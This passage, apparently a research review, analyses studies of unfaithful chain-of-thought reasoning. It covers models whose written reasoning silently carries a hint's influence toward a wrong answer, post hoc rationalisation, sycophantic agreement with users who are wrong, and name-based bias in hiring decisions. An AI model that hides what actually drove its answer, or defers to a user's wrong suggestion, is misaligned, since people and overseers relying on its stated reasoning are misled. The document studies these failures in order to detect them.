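For the 1.5B model, the two curves nearly coincide along their whole length. Ordinary reasoning moved this model towards its conclusion about as strongly and as quickly as hinted reasoning did. This comparison isn't a true matched control, because the clean traces reach a different answer and the model finishing the trace didn't write it. It is still a good reason not to treat a gradual climb as evidence of a hint.

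Qwen3-1.7B didn't always follow the trace. On seven of 35 questions it mostly rejected the hinted reasoning, giving the hinted answer only about 15% of the time even after the whole trace. It had almost never given that answer unprompted. On six other questions it followed the hinted reasoning and mostly rejected the correct reasoning, and it had hardly ever given the correct answer to those unprompted. The author concludes that the model resists because of what it already believes, not because it notices a bias. If so, the word "subtle" in Macar and colleagues' description may partly reflect their choice of questions. They kept only questions where a hint could change the 14B model's answer, and it may have had no firm view on those.

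Even with a clean-trace control, a gradual rise in the influence curve wouldn't show that the hinted model settled on its answer gradually. The curve measures how far the text so far persuades a model that never received the hint. The hinted model could settle on (B) at the first sentence and then write one argument after another for it, which researchers call post hoc rationalisation. Each argument would persuade the unhinted model a little more, so the curve would still climb gradually. Macar and colleagues accept that their findings partly reflect post hoc rationalisation, but they think genuine though biased reasoning is the better description overall.

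### Evidence from the sentences themselves

Some of the group's other tests avoid the selection problem by checking how the hint changes the wording. A footnote in *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* reports a comparison of the model's token probabilities with and without the hint. The sentences that most raised the probability of the hinted answer also tended to be the ones that the hint itself made more likely by the largest amount. Selecting traces by their answer can't produce this pattern, because if the hint did nothing, every sentence would be equally likely with and without it.

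This is probably the best evidence that the hint itself contributes to the climb, but the footnote gives no figures. It also mentions single sentences with especially large effects. That fits less well with a diffuse influence, although a trace can contain both a few large steps and many small ones.

The hint also affects backtracking, where a model stops to question what it has just written. DeepSeek's models usually mark this with the word "Wait", which is the 65th most common token in the 14B model's answers to MMLU questions but only the 2,072nd most common word on the English-language internet. Across their full set of traces, Macar and colleagues found "Wait" 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. This happened even though models often use "Wait" to bring up the hint ("Wait, the professor suggested..."), which should raise the count.

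Other words of doubt, such as "maybe" and "alternatively", also became rarer. A simple classifier that the group trained on word frequencies alone told hinted traces from unhinted ones with 65 to 75% accuracy. So the bias measurably changes the vocabulary, even though a reader may not find a flaw in any one trace. When the group informally asked a smaller model to find the mistake in a hinted trace, it consistently found none. Frontier models of the time often accepted the faulty reasoning too, although they could easily answer the question on its own.

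The group tested a version of the idea that less backtracking explains the whole effect. A reasoning model normally corrects the doubtful statements it makes. If a hint stops it from correcting those that favour the hinted answer, they will accumulate, even if the hint doesn't affect which statements the model initially makes. The group found that hints do affect error correction, but found no evidence that this accounts for the entire effect.

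The 30% figure is limited because it covers every "Wait", regardless of what came before. Under the nudging account, a model should correct itself less often after statements that favour the hinted answer and more often after statements that oppose it. An overall drop could also mean that a model expresses less doubt when the prompt has already supplied an answer.

### An unstated cue: names on résumés

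The group's other case for nudging involves a cue that isn't presented as a hint. Macar and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, eight résumés for a mid-level IT job and asked whether to interview the candidate. They changed only the name on each résumé, to suggest a Black or White woman or man. They chose résumés on which the model's decision varied from run to run, with an average interview rate of 46%. Models almost never mention race or gender in their reasoning on this kind of task.

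Each group of similar sentences had only a small effect on the interview rate. The largest increase came from "But the question is whether he should be interviewed", which added 7.5 points on one résumé, presumably because it makes clear that the decision is about interviewing, not yet about hiring. The largest decrease was 5.9 points, on another résumé, after a remark that the candidate speaks English and Spanish.

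The widest gap in decisions was between Black women and White men. For this pair, a sentence group's effect on the decision correlated with the difference in how often the group appeared for the two candidates (r = .25, p = .004), in the direction of the bias in the decisions. The name therefore seems to affect the decision partly by making some mildly persuasive sentences more common. However, the difference in frequency accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the effect.

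*unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* has a more concrete example. The candidate's race and gender changed how often the model called the candidate too senior for the role, and how often it then changed direction and pointed out the value of seniority. Similarly, the hint in the exam questions affects both which points the model raises and which it retracts.

A separate regression suggests that most of the bias passes through the text. For each résumé, Macar and colleagues predicted the decision from the candidate's identity and from which of 16 groups of sentences appeared in the trace. The sentences statistically mediated 77.5% of the demographic effect on average, and the mediation was significant for five of the eight résumés. This figure comes from a regression rather than resampling, and it may be too high because it can count sentences that merely accompany a decision the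 earlier reasoning has already settled.

The group kept every trace regardless of its decision, so selection cannot explain the correlation. In this respect, the résumé study is stronger evidence than the exam questions. It supports the part of the account in which influence is spread across many sentences that each matter a little. But it includes no influence curve, so it doesn't show whether the bias builds up steadily along the trace or mostly at one stage.

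### Do hints usually fail?

Macar and colleagues also argue for a mild bias on the grounds that hints leave the answer unchanged more than 80% of the time. That would be surprising if a hint took over the reasoning whenever the prompt contained one.

The figure comes from Chua and Evans, who tested the full DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model than the one in the transplant experiment. With the professor hint, it switched to the hinted answer on 18.7% of the questions where it had originally answered something else. Other studies found higher rates. In Young's study of 12 models, the models switched to the hinted answer in about 29% of hinted runs. Linzmayer and Elhadad gave medical questions to the same 14B model that Macar and colleagues used, and it adopted a wrong answer 73% of the time when the prompt simply asserted it. The questions were hard for this model, which got only 47% right without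 a hint. Nudging could also account for the 73%, since small biases can add up to a large one over a long trace. But if nudging fits both a 19% rate and a 73% rate, neither is much evidence for it.

The larger problem is that a failure rate only measures the average effect. A hint could slightly bias every trace, making the hinted answer 19 points more likely on each question, or it could determine the answer in 19% of traces and have no effect on the rest. Either way, it would succeed 19% of the time. Chua and Evans sampled only one answer per question, so we can't tell from their data which happened.

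Running each question 100 times would reveal questions on which the model always gives the hinted answer. But if the hint makes that answer 20 percentage points more common on some question, the repeated runs wouldn't show whether it determined the answer in a fifth of them or slightly biased all of them.

If the hint takes over a chain of thought, the model should at some point write something it would almost never have written otherwise. If the hint only nudges it, the probabilities should shift modestly in many places. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* offers the hunch, not yet systematically tested, that a typical token goes from a probability of 10% to 15%, and that few go from 0.01% to 90% unless they mention the hint itself.

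## Does a single step decide the answer?

In some traces, a single sentence appears to decide the answer. Duszenko gave models conversations in which a user suggests a wrong answer, then searched the reasoning for sentences after which the model became far less likely to answer correctly. Duszenko calls these sentences sycophantic anchors, where sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. In one model, 87% of the traces that ended in agreement contained at least one anchor. Some of the study's figures are inconsistent with each other, which weakens what would otherwise look like strong evidence for the abrupt pattern.

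### Sycophantic anchors

The questions come from ARC, a collection of school science questions, and each conversation has five turns. In the first four, the user and the assistant talk about the topic, and the user reveals some uncertainty or personal stake, such as a biology exam the next day. In the fifth, the user asks the question and suggests a wrong answer. Duszenko used several turns because models usually answered correctly when a user just added "I think it's X" to a question. To distinguish agreeing with the user from not knowing the answer, Duszenko also asked each question ten times without any conversation and kept only those the model got right more than half the time.

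Duszenko then drew 20 continuations from each point in the trace, with the user's suggestion still in the prompt, and compared neighbouring points:

importance of a sentence = accuracy just before it − accuracy just after it

A sentence is a sycophantic anchor if its importance is at least 50 percentage points, and a correct reasoning anchor if it raises accuracy by at least 50 percentage points.

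The study covers four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, but its figures on how common anchors are and where they occur come from only one, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. For this model, Duszenko analysed 101 traces that ended in the user's wrong answer and 408 that ended in the correct one. Anchors appeared in 87% of the first group and 13% of the second. The sycophantic anchors clustered between 5 and 15% of the way through, or in the first three sentences of a 20-sentence trace.

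Duszenko infers that agreement depends on individual pivotal sentences, while correct reasoning is spread over the trace. The comparison doesn't establish this, because accuracy had to change by very different amounts in the two groups. Suppose accuracy starts at 80%, which is about the share of the 509 traces that ended correctly. A trace that ends in the wrong answer must lose all 80 points, so a single 50-point drop is not surprising. A trace that ends correctly gains only 20 points overall, so it cannot contain a 50-point rise unless accuracy falls first. A fairer comparison would use matched clean traces, in which the model reaches the same wrong answer without any suggestion from the user. These would show whether this model's mistakes are usually abrupt.

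### The tsunami conversation

Duszenko's main example is a question about which geological events are most common along tectonic plate boundaries. The correct answer is earthquakes and volcanoes. The user suggests tidal waves and sedimentation instead, after mentioning that the 2011 earthquake and tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village in Japan.

After each sentence, Duszenko calculated the logarithm of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the suggested answer's. A positive value means the correct answer was more probable. The table converts these values into odds, assuming the logarithms are natural.

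| Sentence | Content | Change | Log ratio afterwards | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Doubts that sedimentation is closely linked to plate boundaries | +0.9 | +5.4 | about 220 to 1 for the correct answer |
| 5 | Cites the user's village and leans towards tidal waves | −7.8 | −2.4 | about 11 to 1 for the suggested answer |
| 6 | Says earthquakes and volcanoes are "definitely related" | +2.4 | about 0 | roughly even |
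| 7 | Argues that tsunamis may be more directly linked | −0.6 | about −0.6 | nearly 2 to 1 for the suggested answer |

The fall at sentence 5 is very large, but it is poor evidence about silent hints. The model gives the user's experience as a reason for its choice, so anyone reading the trace would see the influence. The log ratio also comes from answer forcing, in which Duszenko added the words "the answer is" and measured the probability of each option. An anchor is defined using continuations, so the example doesn't show how often the model would have recovered if it had kept reasoning.

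Sentence 5 also names an answer, and a forced answer can match a named answer regardless of the reasoning before it. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models correct worked solutions to school maths problems but changed the last line to state a wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B repeated the wrong answer in 98% of cases. The effect was much weaker in larger models, and Qwen2.5-32B repeated it in only 1% of cases. "I'm leaning towards tidal waves" is less definite than a final answer line, but the same tendency probably makes the drop look larger.

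Duszenko describes the model as already committed to the wrong answer after sentence 5. The next sentence brings the odds back to about even, so by this measure the commitment was not yet firm.

### More anchors than the traces can hold

Duszenko reports 1,462 sycophantic anchors in total, which would average more than 14 per trace over 101 traces. Since 13% of these traces contain no anchor, the rest would have to average about 17.

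Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so after two drops of 50 points it must recover before it can drop that far again. The densest possible pattern repeats two drops and a full recovery in one sentence, which allows at most 14 drops in a trace of 20 sentences, roughly the average length in the study. A trace needs at least 25 sentences to fit 17 drops, though the sycophantic traces may be longer than the rest. Even then, the model would have to swing between near-certainty of the right answer and near-certainty of the wrong one throughout the trace.

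There is a tighter limit for all the traces together. Accuracy is a martingale here, because the original traces and the continuations come from the same model with the same prompts and sampling settings. With no expected drift, the changes at different sentences are uncorrelated, and their expected squares add up to the variance of the final result:

expected sum of squared changes = A₀ × (1 − A₀) ≤ 0.25

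Here A₀ is the accuracy before the first sentence. A change of 50 points or more, in either direction, contributes at least 0.5² = 0.25, so a trace can contain at most one such change on average.

Sycophantic traces could have more than their share of these changes, but the total across all responses should still stay within the limit. Duszenko generated 1,101 responses and analysed 509 of them. All 1,101 together should contain at most about 1,100 true changes of this size, but Duszenko reports 1,822 in the 509 alone, including 360 correct reasoning anchors. With 20 continuations per point, sampling error will create some false anchors, but it is unlikely to create enough to explain the excess.

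Other measurements also make it unlikely that the answer changes constantly. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* reports about three short-lived answer changes per trace on multiple-choice and numerical questions, even with forced answers. In maths problems without any misleading remark, Zhou and colleagues took 379 points at which a 1.5-billion-parameter model already had the correct answer and sampled four continuations from each. All four continuations kept the correct answer at 348 of these points.

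Duszenko doesn't explain the count. The tally may have compared accuracy after each sentence with accuracy at the start of the trace, rather than accuracy just before that sentence. After one early drop in accuracy, every later sentence would count as an anchor, giving about the reported number. This would also explain why some of Duszenko's examples look harmless, such as a remark that bacteria live everywhere from the deep ocean to hot springs. But this guess doesn't explain the reported positions. If well over half of a trace's sentences are anchors, they cannot all lie within a tenth of its length, although their distribution could still peak there.

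The uncertainty also affects the 87% figure, which depends on the same calculation. If the tally used the start of the trace as its reference, the figure would mean only that accuracy ended much lower than it began, as it must in most traces that end in a wrong answer. Duszenko has released the code and data, so someone could recount the anchors.

### The commitment boundary

Better evidence for sudden changes comes from traces without hints. Scalena and colleagues forced the model to answer after every sentence and measured the probability of its final answer. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions.

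To compare traces, they rescaled this probability so that 0 is its value without any reasoning and 1 is its value after the whole trace. For gpt-oss-20b on competition maths, most values were near 0 or near 1. In 3,119 traces by the same model, the largest rise at a single sentence was a median of 4.6 times the second-largest. If the probability had climbed in equal steps, the ratio would have been 1. The probabilities come directly from the model's output, so sampling error among continuations cannot explain the result.

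Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. Even a trace that climbs steadily has one by definition, so the evidence for abruptness is the ratio, not the boundary's existence. The boundary's position depended strongly on the model. Gemma typically reached it after 13 to 23% of the tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%. A hinted trace may therefore reach the boundary early simply because its model usually does.

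Scalena and colleagues' choice of traces matters here because it favours problems where reasoning produces an answer that the model didn't already have. They left out traces in which the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and those in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 50 points. Confidence could still rise over several sentences in the remaining traces, but in a long calculation the result may be unavailable until the last line of arithmetic. Questions in hint experiments are often different. On the questions that Macar and colleagues used, the model already gave the hinted answer about 30% of the time without the hint, and a trace may only need to shift the model's preference among options listed in the prompt.

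Answer forcing is also biased towards showing jumps, since a forced answer may change only when a calculation is complete, even if much earlier sentences led to the change. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the words they add push the model to commit to an answer.

They also tested the boundary by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on difficult competition problems. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed the same share after it. The two conditions weren't quite equivalent. When they altered numbers before the boundary, they also cut off the rest of the trace, so no later text could correct the changes. When they altered numbers after it, the model still had the whole intact calculation from before the boundary. The gap is large enough to suggest that the text before the boundary matters more,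 but its exact size means little.

In many traces, the model first became confident in an answer other than its final one and later gave it up. These traces averaged 688 tokens, against 306 for those that went directly from no answer to the final one. A model can therefore change its mind abruptly more than once, but in all the traces that Scalena and colleagues analysed, its confidence in the final answer stayed above the halfway level after the boundary.

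In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for commitment in the models' internal states instead. They used the logit lens, which converts an internal state into probabilities for the next token as if the model had to produce one immediately. They counted a model as committed once the correct answer had a probability above 30%. They tested nine models on seven sets of reasoning problems, again without hints. At 61.9% of steps, the model had either both committed internally and stated the answer in its text, or done neither. In 58% of the mismatches they flagged, the internal signal had stopped changing while the model kept writing.

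Another 20% of the mismatches were large internal changes from one step to the next that the text didn't show. Li and colleagues cut traces at these points and found that the model generally did no worse than when they cut elsewhere. They conclude that many of the jumps mark where the model finishes committing to an answer. A large jump may be the end of a process that began several sentences earlier. Their measurements cover only the correct answer, so they don't show whether models settle on wrong answers in the same way.

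### How jumps average into a slope

An average over many traces can rise smoothly even if every trace changes abruptly. For example, in ten traces of ten steps each, the rate of the hinted answer could jump from 10% to 90% at step 1 in the first trace, at step 2 in the second, and so on.

| | Start | Step 2 | Step 4 | Step 6 | Step 8 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace that jumps at step 3 | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
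| Trace that jumps at step 7 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Mean of all ten traces | 10% | 26% | 42% | 58% | 74% | 90% |
| Median of all ten traces | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The mean rises by eight points at every step, although no individual trace changes by eight points at any step. Ten traces that each climbed steadily would give the same mean.

Unlike the mean, the median stays at 10% until half the traces have jumped, then rises abruptly to 90%. The smooth median that Macar and colleagues report for their 40 questions is therefore better evidence of gradual change than a smooth mean would be. It isn't conclusive, because jumps of different sizes from different starting levels can also produce a smooth median.

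Garcia measured an averaged curve by having Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, write solutions to 200 school maths problems and forcing an answer after each step. The test was repeated with the 7B version.

| Model | No steps | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Full solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1.5% | 2% | 14% | 27% | 24% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.5% | 2% | 8% | 14% | 16% | 49% |

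Garcia concludes that the answer builds gradually through the intermediate steps. That is a fair description of the problems as a group, since the share that the model can already answer correctly rises gradually. But each forced answer is either right or wrong, so the score for any one problem is always 0 or 1 and cannot rise gradually.

The data don't show that the model's answers form abruptly either. Garcia always took the model's most probable answer, so with only two possible answers, a rise in the right answer's probability from 45% to 55% would change the score from 0 to 1. The same results could come from sudden changes on individual problems or from gradual ones that crossed a threshold. Telling these apart would require the probability of each answer at each step for each problem.

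### Telling a ramp from a jump

The simplest statistic for such data is the largest single rise as a share of the trace's total rise. This share is 1/40 for a steady climb over 40 sentences and close to 1 for a single jump. Scalena and colleagues used the ratio of the largest rise to the second-largest, which shows whether one sentence stands out from all the others. Researchers need both numbers because a trace with two equal jumps has a ratio of 1, like a steady climb, but its largest rise is half of the total.

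Bimodality is weaker evidence because gradual change can also produce it. Suppose each sentence adds the same amount of support, so that the log odds of an answer rise from −10 to +10 in steps of 1. Of the 21 resulting probabilities, 16 are below 10% or above 90%, because equal steps in log odds change the probability less near 0 and 1. A histogram would therefore have two peaks. The two largest rises would be equal, at 23 percentage points each, so the ratio would correctly show that no single sentence stood out.

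The spread between traces also helps distinguish sudden jumps from steady climbs. In the ten-trace example, five traces are at 10% and five at 90% after step 5, a standard deviation of 40 points. If all ten had climbed steadily, they would be at 50% and the spread would be zero. Differences between questions add to the spread, so it is best to compare several traces of the same question.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), a study of arithmetic, separates the first point at which a forced answer is correct from the point after which it stays correct. The same distinction applies to a hinted answer. If both points fall at the same sentence, the model switched once and stayed there. If they are far apart, it wavered, and the largest jump may not have been the one that lasted. In the tsunami trace, the suggested answer first leads after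 sentence 5 but loses the lead at sentence 6.

Researchers can also line up traces at their largest jumps before averaging them, which prevents differences in timing from smoothing the curve. This can create a jump out of noise, because every noisy curve has a largest rise. They should therefore measure the jump's size with new continuations, not the ones used to find it.

A resampled curve that climbs steadily from 10 to 90% over 40 sentences rises two points per sentence. With 100 continuations at each point, the error in one measured change is about seven points near the middle of the climb. Individual rises would therefore be mostly noise, but a true jump of 80 points would still be easy to see. The 40 curves from Macar and colleagues are precise enough to show whether jumps of that size are common in silent hinted traces.

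### Do anchors contradict nudged reasoning?

The experiments that favour sudden changes differ from the transplant experiment in almost every respect.

| | Macar and colleagues | Duszenko | Scalena and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | One remark about a professor's opinion | A five-turn conversation and a wrong suggestion | None |
| Cue in the reasoning | Never mentioned | Sometimes mentioned | No cue |
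| Questions | The model is often unsure | The model is usually right when asked neutrally | The model needs reasoning to answer |
| Measurement | Continuations without the hint | Continuations with the suggestion in the prompt | Forced answers |
| Reported pattern | Mostly a gradual rise | Drops of at least 50 points | One rise much larger than the rest |

The questions alone could explain some of the difference. Duszenko chose questions that the model could answer, so the user's suggestion had to overturn the model's usual answer. That leaves more room for a large fall than on a question where the model already gives the wrong answer 30% of the time.

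Mentions of the suggestion are probably more important. When a model writes that it will go along with the user, the suggestion enters the reasoning all at once. Duszenko had Claude Opus 4.5 sort the anchors into six types, and 22% of the anchors openly acknowledged the user's answer and agreed with it. The largest type, at 41%, was plausible but incorrect reasoning, which could also occur in a silent trace. However, Claude classified each sentence on its own, so the results don't show how many anchors came from traces that never mentioned the suggestion. Only those anchors could be compared with silent hinted traces.

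Duszenko left the user's suggestion in the prompt, so this measure also doesn't show how much of an anchor's effect is due to that suggestion. A false claim about tsunamis might mislead the model just as much if nobody had suggested an answer. Macar and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the hint before having the model continue.

The threshold determines which effects are detected. A trace that loses 80 points in ten equal steps contains no anchor at the 50-point threshold, however strong the user's influence. Duszenko also tried lower thresholds, and at ten points, 45% of the Llama model's sentences qualified. That figure isn't evidence of many small effects, because with 20 continuations from each point in the trace, noise alone would push more than half of all sentences past the ten-point threshold wherever accuracy is near 50%.

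Large jumps are compatible with nudged reasoning, since a hint may make a decisive sentence only slightly more likely. To contradict the nudging account, researchers would have to find decisive sentences that are common with the hint and almost never appear without it. The tsunami sentence is surely one, since the model would have had no reason to bring up the village if the user hadn't mentioned it, but it also reveals the hint's influence. No study has measured how often a silent trace contains a sentence of this kind.

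## Does the kind of hint change when its influence appears?

The transplant results so far come from answer hints. On medical questions, Linzmayer and Elhadad compared an answer hint, which only asserts the answer, with an evidence hint, which makes a false clinical claim. The transplanted reasoning typically raised the probability of the hinted answer above 50% about a third of the way through the trace with the evidence hint, and almost three quarters of the way through with the answer hint. The comparison covers one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and the late rise may only reflect when that model usually settles on an answer.

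### Two hints for the same wrong answer

The questions come from MedMisBench, a set of clinician-reviewed medical questions. Each of the 8,627 questions has a fabricated claim that supports one wrong option. One claim is that segment VIII of the liver belongs to the left bile ducts, when it belongs to the right. For each question, Linzmayer and Elhadad wrote an answer hint that names the same wrong option, such as "The correct answer is D." The claim or the answer hint appears as a single sentence after the options, and the rest of the prompt stays the same.

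The bare assertion was the stronger hint. The 14B model chose the hinted answer on 12% of questions without a hint, 63% with the false claim and 73% with the assertion. The gap between the two hints was wider for gpt-oss-120b (43% and 62%) and GPT-5.4 (21% and 49%).

For the transplant experiment, Linzmayer and Elhadad used 1,153 questions where the hint names no source and the false claim reinterprets a detail already in the question. On these questions, the 14B model adopted the hinted answer in 1,779 traces, 208 of which were silent. Silent traces were rarer with the evidence hint, so the researchers sampled each question ten times per condition to find 20 for each kind of hint.

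With an evidence hint, a silent trace cannot repeat the planted claim, but its reasoning can still build on it. For example, the model could treat a symptom as a sign of the wrong disease without stating the planted claim that links the two.

### An early rise and a late one

Linzmayer and Elhadad summarised each influence curve V with two numbers. One is x50, the earliest position at which at least half of the continuations give the hinted answer:

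x50 = smallest i/N for which V(i) ≥ 0.5

The other is the area under the curve, or AUC. Because position runs from 0 to 1, this area equals the curve's average height, which is the mean rate of the hinted answer along the trace. An AUC of 0.5 here means that the hinted answer made up half of the continuations on average. It does not indicate guessing, as it would for the common classifier score also called AUC.

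The median x50 was 0.35 for evidence hints and 0.72 for answer hints, or around sentence 31 of 88 and sentence 53 of 74 in traces of median length. The AUC, which is less sensitive to noise, also indicates that evidence hints have their influence earlier, with a median of 0.56 against 0.24 for answer hints. A Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two groups, gave p < 0.001 for both measures.

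Together, the two numbers also limit the possible shapes of the curves. If a curve jumps from 0 to 100% at x50, its AUC is 1 − x50. If it climbs in a straight line to 50% at x50, then in another straight line to 100% at the end, its AUC is 0.75 − x50/2. Both formulas are linear, so they hold for medians as well as single traces.

| Hint | x50 | Reported AUC | AUC for a single jump | AUC for a steady climb |
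|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Answer | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

The evidence figure is close to what a steady climb would give, but it could also come from jumps if noise made x50 too early or the final rate was below 100%. The answer figure is well below what a steady climb would give, so these curves must have stayed low for most of the trace and risen near the end. Linzmayer and Elhadad consider both results consistent with nudged reasoning. For the answer hint, this would mean the early nudges left the hinted answer improbable until late in the trace.

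Neither summary adjusts for a curve's starting value. If two curves jump to 100% at position 0.6, one from 0% and the other from 30%, their AUCs are 0.40 and 0.58, even though the timing is the same. The test compares two groups of traces rather than two hints on the same question, so a higher baseline in the evidence group would exaggerate the difference. Rescaling each curve to run from 0 at its start to 1 at its end would remove this problem.

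### Traces that resisted the hint

For the reverse experiment, Linzmayer and Elhadad took another 40 silent traces in which the model had resisted the hint, 20 for each kind of hint, and moved them onto the prompt that contained the hint. These traces came from different questions than before, and the researchers favoured questions with a high hinted rate so that the curves had room to fall. Here x50 is the first position at which the rate is 50% or lower.

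The rate fell sooner with evidence hints than with answer hints. The median x50 was 0.29 for evidence hints and 0.55 for answer hints (p = 0.046), and the AUC was 0.37 and 0.56, respectively (p = 0.007). After the whole trace, the model still gave the hinted answer 28% of the time if the prompt contained the answer hint's assertion, but 3% if it contained the evidence hint's false claim.

One answer-hint trace never fell to 50%, so it has no x50 and the researchers left it out of that comparison. Counting it as later than all the others would, if anything, make the gap slightly larger. Three evidence traces and one answer trace were already at or below 50% before any reasoning, so they count as zero.

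The result fits the idea that evidence acts early. Once the model has interpreted the symptoms in some other way, a false claim about them can have little effect, while an assertion about the answer can still affect the final choice. But the difference could also come from the strength of the hints. The assertion was the stronger hint overall, so its curves may have reached 50% later only because they started higher. For example, if two curves each fall by one percentage point for every 1% of the trace, one that starts at 70% reaches 50% at position 0.20, and one that starts at 95% reaches it at 0.45. The reverse experiment therefore shows that it takes more reasoning to overcome an assertion, but not that the assertion acts late.

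### Why evidence might act earlier

A plausible but untested explanation for the difference is that a false clinical claim can enter the reasoning as a premise. A model working through a case usually starts with the findings, and in these questions the claim changes what one of the findings means. If the model accepts the new meaning, its later inferences from that finding lean towards the hinted answer. A model that continues the reasoning from this point without seeing the hint starts with the premise already accepted, so it often reaches the same conclusion.

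An assertion that the answer is D gives the model nothing to reason from. The model can use it most directly when choosing between options, which it may do only after going through the findings and comparing the candidates. Until then, the trace may look much like one produced without the hint.

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that a silent hint works only if the model can connect a sentence to the hinted answer in a single forward pass, which points to the same conclusion. An evidence hint already contains that connection. With an answer hint, the model must find it, and on a hard medical question it may not be able to until it has written out much of the case.

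If this is right, the timing should depend on where a claim becomes relevant, not just on whether the hint contains evidence. MedMisBench also includes fake contraindications, which are false reasons not to use a treatment. A model will probably consider these only when it is choosing between treatments, so a fake contraindication should influence the model later than a false claim about a symptom. If both influenced it equally early, that would count against the explanation.

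### The model may simply decide late

Linzmayer and Elhadad's main reservation is that the late rise with answer hints may only reflect when the model normally commits to an answer. Every trace in the main experiment ends in the hinted answer, so its curve has to rise somewhere. If the model usually compares options for most of a medical trace and settles on one in the last third, a trace that ends in a wrong answer will have an x50 of around 0.7 even without a hint in the prompt.

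Models also commit late in some other settings. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, had a small non-reasoning model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, solve 50 school maths problems. At regular points in each solution, they forced five answers and counted the model as committed once at least four matched its eventual answer. Without a hint, the median commitment point was 73% of the way through the solution. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* likewise finds that forced answers in arithmetic traces become stably correct mostly near the end. Neither result establishes when a 14B reasoning model commits on a medical question, and Scalena and colleagues found that commitment boundaries came much earlier in some models than in others.

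Shen and colleagues also repeated each problem with the correct answer added as a hint, and the median point of commitment fell from 0.73 to 0.03. By this measure, an answer hint acted almost immediately, although it acts late in the medical transplants. The two results are compatible because the hint was still in the prompt when Shen and colleagues forced an answer, so the model could copy it. In a transplant, only the written reasoning can carry the hint's influence. The medical study therefore shows that the written reasoning comes to favour the hinted answer late, but the model might have been ready to give that answer from the beginning.

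The objection doesn't remove the difference between the two kinds of hint, because the same model wrote both sets of traces and their lengths were similar. But it leaves open which hint changes the model's usual timing. If clean traces that reach the same wrong answers also have an x50 near 0.72, evidence hints make the model commit earlier and answer hints don't change the timing. If their x50 is near 0.35, answer hints make the model commit later and evidence hints don't change the timing. A value in between would mean that both effects occur.

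To settle this, researchers would need three silent traces for each question that all end in the same wrong option: one written with the false claim, one with the assertion and one without a hint. MedMisBench suits this design because both hints for a question already point to the same option. Researchers would cut and resample all three traces on the plain question, then compare their timing within each question, which would also remove differences in baseline.

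The clean traces would be the hardest to collect. If an unhinted model picks the wrong option 5% of the time, it takes about 59 runs to have a 95% chance of getting at least one suitable trace. Resampling would be feasible, though. The main experiment used about 720 continuations per trace, so three traces for each of 20 questions would need roughly 43,000, compared with the 28,870 that Linzmayer and Elhadad drew.

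*Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning* reports nearly identical curves for hinted and clean traces, which gives the objection some support, though not on medical questions.

### Why was the rise steadier on general-knowledge questions?

Macar and colleagues also used an answer hint, with the same 14B model and sampling settings, but their curves usually rose gradually. The two experiments differ in several ways.

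| | General-knowledge study | Medical study |
|---|---|---|
| Options per question | Four | Four to 13 |
| Answer hint | A professor thinks the answer is B | The correct answer is D |
| Length of traces | Mostly under 40 sentences | Median of 74 sentences |
| Required effect of the hint | At least 10 points, from 100 runs per condition | More than 20 points, from ten runs per condition |
| Position of cuts | After every sentence | After every fourth sentence |
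| Continuations per cut | 100 | 30 |

The wider spacing of the cuts cannot explain the late rise. Four sentences are about 5% of a 74-sentence trace, so the spacing can shift x50 by only a few hundredths. The stricter selection threshold picks out questions on which the hint works better, but there is no obvious reason for this to delay the hint's influence.

Trace length could matter more, because both studies plot position as a fraction of the trace. Suppose the model always makes its decision over the last 20 sentences. In a 30-sentence trace, the rise would begin a third of the way through and look gradual. In a 74-sentence trace, it would begin 73% of the way through and look late and steep, even though the process is the same.

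The baseline may also affect when a hint's influence appears. The general-knowledge questions started from an average of 30%, which is already close to one half. In the medical subset, on questions that the 14B model had first answered correctly, it picked the later hinted option in only 5% of further unhinted runs. If every sentence raises the log odds of the hinted answer by the same amount, a curve that goes from 30 to 99% reaches one half after 16% of the trace, while a curve that goes from 5 to 90% reaches it after 57%. A hint whose influence grows steadily can therefore appear to act early on one set of questions and late on another.

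These possibilities are easy to separate with existing data. Plotting the medical curves by the number of sentences left would show whether length explains the delay, and converting the rates to log odds would show how much of the delay comes from a low baseline.

### Other ways in which hints differ

An answer hint can also vary in its source. Linzmayer and Elhadad found that a hint attributed to a clinical guideline increased how often GPT-5.4 gave the hinted answer by 71 points, compared with 53 points for a hint with no source and 4 points for one attributed to the patient. They measured only final answers, so it isn't known whether a hint from a more trusted source also influences the chain of thought earlier.

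*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) compares three kinds of answer hint: an expert's suggestion, an answer placed in the model's own earlier turn, and an answer in a metadata tag. The hint in the model's earlier turn changed the most final answers, and the metadata tag changed the fewest. But the paper tracks the hint along the chain of thought only for the expert's suggestion, so its results don't show whether the kind of hint changes when the influence appears.

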